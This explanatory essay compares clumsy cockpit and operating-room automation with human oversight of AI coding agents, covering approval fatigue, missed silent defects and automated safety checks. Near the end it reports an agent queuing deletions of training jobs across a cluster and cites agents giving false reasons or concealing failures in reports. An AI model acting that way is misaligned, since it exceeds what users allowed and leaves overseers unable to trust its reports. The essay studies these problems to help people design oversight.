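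The differences in performance were generally small, but any that appeared favored the older DC-9. The MD-88 crews also rated their workload higher than the DC-9 crews did. The two groups did not differ in the severity of their errors or in their answers to the attitude questionnaires.

This result counts against the assumption that a glass cockpit reduces work. It is weaker evidence for clumsy automation, because the higher rating covers the whole flight, and the automation might have added a little work throughout rather than extra work at the busy moments. Different pilots flew the two aircraft, so some of the difference could also come from the crews. The result concerns only one pair of aircraft on one mission, which may have contained more or fewer late changes than a typical flight.

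*Automation, task difficulty, and aircrew performance*, a laboratory study in the journal *Military Psychology*, gives a more favorable result for automation. Two-person crews flew a complex emergency-response mission, with or without an autopilot, under low or high workload. Crews with an autopilot reported less workload. But they performed better on only one of four measures, and on high-workload flights they were worse at solving problems than crews without one.

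The two experiments had conflicting workload results, but they automated different things. An autopilot takes over the continuous job of holding the aircraft steady and needs little attention once a pilot has set it. The MD-88 crews had a whole glass cockpit to manage. The first kind of automation could reduce workload while the second increases it. The crews using the autopilot felt less busy but solved problems less well when the mission was demanding, so workload ratings alone are not enough to judge automation.

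Experience with the equipment also matters. In Chandra's survey, pilots with fewer than 275 hours on aircraft with an FMS found the FMS significantly harder to use than those with more. A late runway change that is routine for an experienced crew may therefore overload a new one. Wiener and Curry noted in 1980 that the level at which demand becomes excessive may vary between operators.

A direct test of clumsiness would give comparable crews the same flight with and without an FMS, add late changes to some flights, and measure workload minute by minute. The autopilot study comes closest because it varied how busy the crews were, but an autopilot has no route to retype. The mechanism is easy to follow and pilots describe it clearly, but it is much less certain how often the extra work outweighs the FMS's benefits on real arrivals.

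### Operating rooms and control rooms

David Woods, Nadine Sarter and the physician Richard Cook applied the idea outside aviation. Woods argued that work in many fields alternates, as a flight does, between slow periods, when people set their own pace, and fast periods, when they have to keep up with events. He gave surgery, space mission control and the control rooms of chemical and power plants as examples. People need the most help in the fast periods, but that is also when they are least able to learn or adjust a tool.

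Cook and Woods (1996), in *Adapting to new technology in the operating room*, studied a hospital's introduction of a new computer system for monitoring patients during anesthesia for heart surgery. The system combined more functions in one machine than the old equipment had, automated some of them, and displayed information differently. Cook and Woods followed how physicians used it during 22 procedures, most involving cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs.

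The new system created mental and physical work, which tended to fall at the busiest times. Cook and Woods identified this as the characteristic feature of clumsy automation. The physicians adjusted the computer to suit the operation and changed their own way of working to suit the computer. Cook and Woods call the first system tailoring and the second task tailoring. Pilots who give up on the FMS and use the panel are doing something similar to task tailoring.

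Twenty-two procedures are enough to show that the pattern occurs outside aviation, but not how common it is. Tailoring may also hide the problem from designers, because a clumsy system can appear to work well when skilled people find ways around it. *Cognitive consequences of clumsy automation on high workload, high consequence human performance*, which reports similar observations from a group of heart-surgery operating rooms, suggests studying these adjustments because they can reveal how people use information in their work.

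Nelson, Byers and colleagues wanted designers of nuclear reactor control rooms to learn from glass cockpits before adding more automation. For *Lessons Learned from Pilot Errors Using Automated Systems in Advanced Technology Aircraft*, they screened 200 reports in which glass-cockpit crews had missed an assigned altitude, and analyzed 31. Errors clustered in setting up the autopilot for a change of altitude and in programming the FMS. This is consistent with the account of late changes, but the sample was small, and Nelson and colleagues cautioned that it might not be representative.

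### What might make automation less clumsy

Woods and his coauthors thought the trouble came from using the technology without enough regard for the demands of the work, not from the technology itself. That means designers and airlines can do something about it.

The simplest remedy is to move the work to a quieter time. Crews can program the likely approach during cruise, and a rule like United's bars them from typing into the FMS at low altitude. But crews cannot prepare for every change, and when an unexpected one comes at low altitude, they have to finish the flight in a simpler mode. The rule therefore limits peak workload by giving up some of the automation's help.

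Training can make that choice easier. Sarter and Woods wanted cockpit teamwork courses to cover how pilots coordinate with the automation as well as with each other. If two pilots prefer different modes, each may find it hard to check what the other has set. Wiener also thought crews needed more coordination training because of automation. He proposed changes to the equipment too, including displays that make errors obvious and systems that take account of what the crew is trying to do.

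Other changes would shorten the busy task itself. The pilots in Chandra's survey most wanted a faster computer. Some also asked for voice or touch-screen entry, or for a keyboard in a more convenient place. An error message that showed the correct format would have helped with the rejected entries.

Chandra tested a more ambitious remedy: removing most of the typing. Six professional 757 and 767 pilots each flew nine simulated scenarios near Denver, with several route changes along the way. In three scenarios, a controller read out the changes, as usual. In another three, the changes appeared as text on the computer's screen, and the pilot still had to type them in. In the last three, the computer also drew the new route on the map display and loaded it automatically, so the pilot could activate it with a single key. The graphical method was best overall, both in Chandra's analysis of how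 long each step took and in the pilots' opinions.

Six pilots are a small sample, but the result makes sense, because the graphical method removes the step that causes most of the trouble. The pilot still has to decide whether the new route is acceptable, but can accept one without much thought. Chandra suspected that automatic reprogramming might give pilots a false sense of security. Pilots in the survey liked the idea of the graphical method but worried about being taken out of the process, and one asked how a crew could confirm that an instruction was meant for its aircraft.

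## How these findings are applied to people who supervise AI agents

A pilot who accepts a new route with a single key does much the same job as someone who clicks "approve" when an AI agent proposes its next step. Several writers have compared supervising agents with supervising older kinds of automation. Most start from "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, rather than from Wiener's work.

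Bainbridge wrote about the operators of automated industrial plants. Automation takes over their routine work and leaves them to watch for faults and step in when one occurs. She thought people were badly placed to do either, and Friedrichsen goes through her reasons in *AI and the ironies of automation*. Experiments on vigilance, which Wiener also studied, had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Stepping in takes skills that fade without practice. The first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned by running it by hand, but their successors may never acquire them.

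Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to step in, may require the most spending on training. Wiener and Curry similarly suspected that fairly reliable equipment might be the most dangerous.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) makes the fullest case that Bainbridge's argument applies to agents. Mitchell and her coauthors claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", because supervising agents weakens the attention and skill it requires. Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's paper to office work. Reinbold's *Ironies of Agentic AI* (2025) adds a comparison with pilots who struggle to take over when an autopilot fails. None of the three builds on Wiener's idea of clumsy automation, though many of their points are close to his.

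Some writers on AI agents look to aviation. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use software agents, cites a 2024 article by Abigail Sellen and Eric Horvitz on what designers of AI copilots can learn from flying. But Haldar complains in *Beyond human in the loop* that the AI community has largely ignored human factors research.

### From doing the work to approving it

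Friedrichsen describes experts who stop doing a job and start watching an AI system do it. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user pursues their own goal while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. Users do much of this judging through permission prompts, in which the agent asks for approval before it takes an action. Mitchell and colleagues warn of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

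Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so these high approval rates don't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which shows that they can say no.

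Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An automated check, in which an AI model instead of a person reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers stopped only six that it had let through, so adding human review to the check would have raised the total to 943.

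The testers were not working on their own projects, so real developers may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automated check its default. The artificial setting is a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the setting was just as artificial at the start. Bainbridge would have predicted this decline, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with.

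Evidence from ordinary use is more mixed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in.

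That seems plausible, and it counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop supervising. But users do not always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who have stopped approving each step also have more reason to interrupt.

Many users have changed the settings to avoid being asked for approval. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Physicians in Cook and Woods's operating-room study also adjusted their new computer to suit their work, but the Claude Code users' adjustments remove the human check.

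### Long explanations and hidden errors

Agents tend to produce too much feedback, unlike glass cockpits, which often gave pilots too little. Mitchell and colleagues note that a supervisor might have to follow an agent's written reasoning, plans, choice of tools, exchanges with other programs and output. They argue that even with all this, the supervisor may be unable to find out why the agent changed its approach. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also identifies overwhelming communication as a problem for users, along with a poor fit between agents and people's mental models.

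Friedrichsen gives the example of an agent that presents a plan for approval before it starts work. The plan may run to 100 lines or more, all in the same confident tone. Most plans are fine, so the reader is likely to miss a serious mistake deep in the text.

Reinbold warns that AI can hide failures until it is too late. Something like this happened to the 737 crew with the old cruise altitude. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch such errors before they cause trouble. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and had a "silent" defect in two, meaning it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

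Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Confidence was a poor guide, as it had been in the cockpit. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Programming skill helped, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixing 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

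A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a task that had failed its check, but in one of 11 tasks when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured whether reviewers missed errors, but not how long the missed errors would have stayed hidden. A third of their tasks contained a silent defect. If real agents produce such defects less often, Bainbridge's argument implies that supervisors will catch a smaller share of them.

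### When the work arrives all at once

Wiener was particularly concerned with timing, which writers on AI discuss less. Reinbold comes closest, describing an engineer woken at 2 a.m. to deal with an agent's failure. A hypothetical example shows how an agent could work well most of the time and still be clumsy in Wiener's sense.

A developer has promised colleagues a software release at noon. Between 9:00 and 9:20, the developer gives tasks to four coding agents, which run for two hours without needing attention. At 11:20 three of them finish, each with a long change that takes 30 minutes to review properly. The fourth has failed halfway through altering a shared database. Other people are using the database, so the developer has to repair it immediately, which takes 40 minutes.

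The developer has 150 minutes of work to do in a 180-minute morning, but 130 minutes of it fall due in the last 40. The developer only has time to repair the database by noon, so either the release is late or three changes go out unread. If the tasks had been smaller, the first changes might have arrived by 10:00, and the developer could have reviewed them during the quiet period.

Parts of this pattern do occur. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m., which ran until 5 a.m., and finding three code changes in the morning. The programmer Simon Willison has described running four agents on four problems and being worn out by 11 a.m. His *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* include the heading "This stuff is exhausting", but also a heading that interruptions are now much less disruptive, which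 does not fit the pattern. These are anecdotes, and they do not show how a supervisor's workload rises and falls over a day.

The number of agents is a poor guide to that workload. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous result in number theory, that one researcher and dozens of agents had produced in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents worked "largely autonomously" and wrote 13 million lines. Nobody could have reviewed that much in 11 days. The proof language lets a computer check every step instead, but most of the work people give to agents has no such checker.

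### Objections to the comparison

An aircraft on approach cannot stop and wait, but most office work can. Friedrichsen concedes this, but replies that companies that buy agents for their speed will expect people to check the output just as fast. He adds that people under stress are bad at careful analysis. The reply is fair, but it implies that the pressure is partly a choice. The manager in the example above could have moved the release to the afternoon, whereas an approach controller cannot delay an aircraft longer than its fuel allows.

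Some failures need an immediate response. During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down programs across a large computing cluster and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. The automated check blocked the attempt. Such actions appear to be a small minority. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, Claude classified nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's models and judged 0.8% of them irreversible.

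Agents also have an advantage over the FMS because they can explain their actions in plain words when asked, and can ask questions themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the FMS had asked about the old cruise altitude, it would have saved its crew a good deal of trouble.

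The answer may be wrong, though. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. Anthropic hid the agent's messages from the automated check in case they persuaded it to make a bad decision. The check performed worse when Anthropic included those messages along with the results from the agent's tools. That test was on an AI reviewer, and people may react differently. But participants in the programming study could question their agent and still missed most of the silent defects.

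A third objection is that airline pilots train and qualify on a particular aircraft, while almost anyone can use an agent for almost any task, and its maker may replace the underlying model within months. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) points out that researchers established the classic effects of automation only in trained operators working in bounded fields. It is an open question whether the effects are weaker, stronger or different elsewhere.

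This weakens the case for applying figures from cockpits directly to agents, but it gives little reason to expect that people who supervise agents will do better. Continental's pilots needed months of flying the 757 to fill some of the gaps in their understanding, and a person whose agent keeps changing may not get that long to learn how it behaves.

The best-supported objection is that AI can do the monitoring too. Wiener and Curry had separated automated monitoring from automated control, and their favorite success, the ground proximity alarm, was a monitor. So is the automated check that beat the testers. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., November 2026) described 1,000 agents that reproduced the Fermat proof in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. A classifier examined every command and file edit before it ran, which no human supervisor could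 have done.

Automated checks also make mistakes. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, Anthropic's check missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. People still have an advantage in this judgment, because a person who asked an agent to "clean up" some work knows whether they meant to include deleting it. Anthropic advised against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

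Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm and Wiener's concern about timing both apply here. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves the decisions to someone who may not have been following, when the session is already going badly.

### Advice for designers

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, most of them drawn from earlier research on automation and human-computer interaction. Other writers make overlapping suggestions. Only a few of these ideas are supported by evidence from AI agents.

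| Advice | Who proposes it | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person only about consequential actions | Mitchell and colleagues | Partial: an automated check that does the sorting caught more dangerous commands than testers did |
| Group related actions into one review | Mitchell and colleagues | Indirect: users reject 39% of whole plans but only 3% of single actions |
| Make failures obvious | Reinbold | Good: people readily noticed faulty code when a check failed |
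| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Mitchell and colleagues | Anthropic's experiment used this method to measure attention, not to improve it |
| Stop after repeated trouble and ask a person | Anthropic | In use, but without a test of how well people take over |
| Have people regularly do the work without AI | Mitchell and colleagues | A proposal without a test on agents |

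Showing reviewers their mistakes may also help. Participants in the programming study fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their first results. Every participant got the feedback, so practice could explain some of that improvement.

Grouping approvals spares people dozens of small interruptions, but it can replace them with one large review when the agent finishes, a drawback that is easy to see from Wiener's work. The developer with four agents already had that problem. Smaller groups, or a ranking that puts the riskiest changes first, would probably suit that developer better.

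Mitchell and colleagues say that supervisors need to track an agent's goal, current state and past actions, and that present interfaces do not support this. A display of the current goal and next step would answer two of the three questions Wiener heard from pilots. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) recommends that agents turn raw logs into evidence a person can read. Both ideas are sensible, but a summary that the agent writes about itself could mislead, so a designer would do better to build the display from the record of its actions.

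Practice at taking over is the remedy closest to Bainbridge's argument. Reinbold recommends simulation and periodic manual work, and the result for advanced programmers suggests that skill in the underlying task is worth preserving. Companies also have the most reason to skip this remedy, because they bought the agent for speed and developers lose some of that speed whenever they work without it. Friedrichsen doubts that managers who adopt agents to save money have realized that better agents may make the people who supervise them more expensive to train.
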